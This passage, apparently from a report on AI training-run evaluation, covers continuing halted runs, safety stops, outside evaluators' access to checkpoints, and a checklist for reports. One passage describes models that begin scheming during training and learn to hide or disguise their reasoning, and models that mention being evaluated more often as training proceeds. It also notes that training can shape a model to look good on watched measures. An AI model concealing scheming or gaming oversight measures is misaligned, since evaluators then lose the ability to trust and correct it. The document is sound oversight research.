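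Stefan and Pullenayegum also applied the method to STAR*D, a trial of treatments for depression. Patients could leave the first treatment early if it wasn't helping or had intolerable side effects. Ignoring those departures slightly overstated how much patients improved.

Continuing runs takes more compute. If 50 runs stop halfway through, finishing 10 of them adds 20% to the compute already used. That may be acceptable for short fine-tuning runs, but a developer with one very large run can't finish only a sample. It can still save the checkpoint that met the limit, prepare it for release and train a copy for a fixed number of further steps. If every run that meets the limit gets the same extension, the developer doesn't need to choose runs at random, but it will have no measurements after the extension ends. Developers can also randomly choose which runs to continue among smaller models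 trained with the same recipe, if they are willing to assume that larger models behave similarly.

Continuing a run can also be unsafe, especially when training gives a model tools or a route to the internet. A run that has just met a safety limit is usually safer to continue than one that has raised an alarm, but the limit may not cover every danger. The team can restrict the draw to runs in well-isolated environments, but its estimates will then describe only those runs.

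### Stops for danger

A team should stop a dangerous run even if that breaks the evaluation plan and leaves a gap in the data, and the person who sees the danger shouldn't have to wait for the next scheduled test. The team then reports the last reading, the reason for the stop and the steps it had planned to test, and marks the run as halted rather than completed. The reason shows that someone was worried enough to act, but it doesn't prove that the danger was real.

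The loss of data is often small enough to describe with a range. Suppose 97 of 100 runs reach the planned end with an average rate of 4%, and the team stops the other three for safety reasons. Each of those three could have ended with a rate anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the average for all 100 lies between 3.9% and 6.9%. Reporting only the 4% would leave out the runs that were most likely to end badly. The team may also be able to test the halted checkpoints in isolation, which requires no further training.

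### Outside access to checkpoints

A published plan is more credible if someone outside the company can check that the developer followed it. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents similar to what its employees have. For assessments of model alignment, this access would include intermediate checkpoints and the developer's test results from across the training run.

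Their main reason is that the final checkpoint may no longer show behaviour seen earlier. A model may start to scheme during training, then learn to hide its reasoning or express it in harmless terms. They also cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being evaluated in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in over 20% later. A test of the final checkpoint would give only the later figure.

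Access to checkpoints would also help evaluators detect favourable stopping. They could retest the checkpoints just before the stop, compare the developer's published readings with its internal records and look for runs missing from the report. But they can't recover checkpoints or records that nobody saved. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because of container resets and early terminations.

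Charnock and colleagues discuss assessments held at the developer's discretion, at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced. As with the timing of tests, visiting only after incidents would over-represent bad periods, and a developer who chooses the dates could over-represent good ones. They recommend continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents and detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove narrowly defined sensitive information from the reports but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would say whether any removal affected their conclusions.

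The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded assessments, but the two completed so far examined agent monitoring and the Hugging Face attack rather than a series of training checkpoints. Developers may also hesitate to reveal valuable training methods. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) suggests starting with a fixed set of outside tests that developers run on their own checkpoints. The tests can run alongside training, so they needn't delay a release. Apollo has a stake in the idea because it plans to carry out such assessments itself.

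Apollo Research also proposes "process reviews", in which developers record what they saw and how they responded each time they changed or branched a run. Each change may be reasonable, but a long series of them can train a model to look good on the measures that developers watch. Apollo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much of this pressure is acceptable, but the record at least lets outsiders see how many changes developers made.

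A report on a training run that stopped on a safety measure should contain:

- every reading, with its training step, including unscheduled tests and failed confirmations;
- the number of prompts and answers behind each reading, where the prompts came from, whether the team had used them before and how it judged violations;
- the stopping rule and test schedule, the date the team wrote them and any departures from them;
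- the gate reading that ended training and the confirmation result for the same checkpoint;
- every run that the team stopped, restarted or branched, with its last reading, the reason and any probability of continuing;
- who made each decision and which results they had seen.
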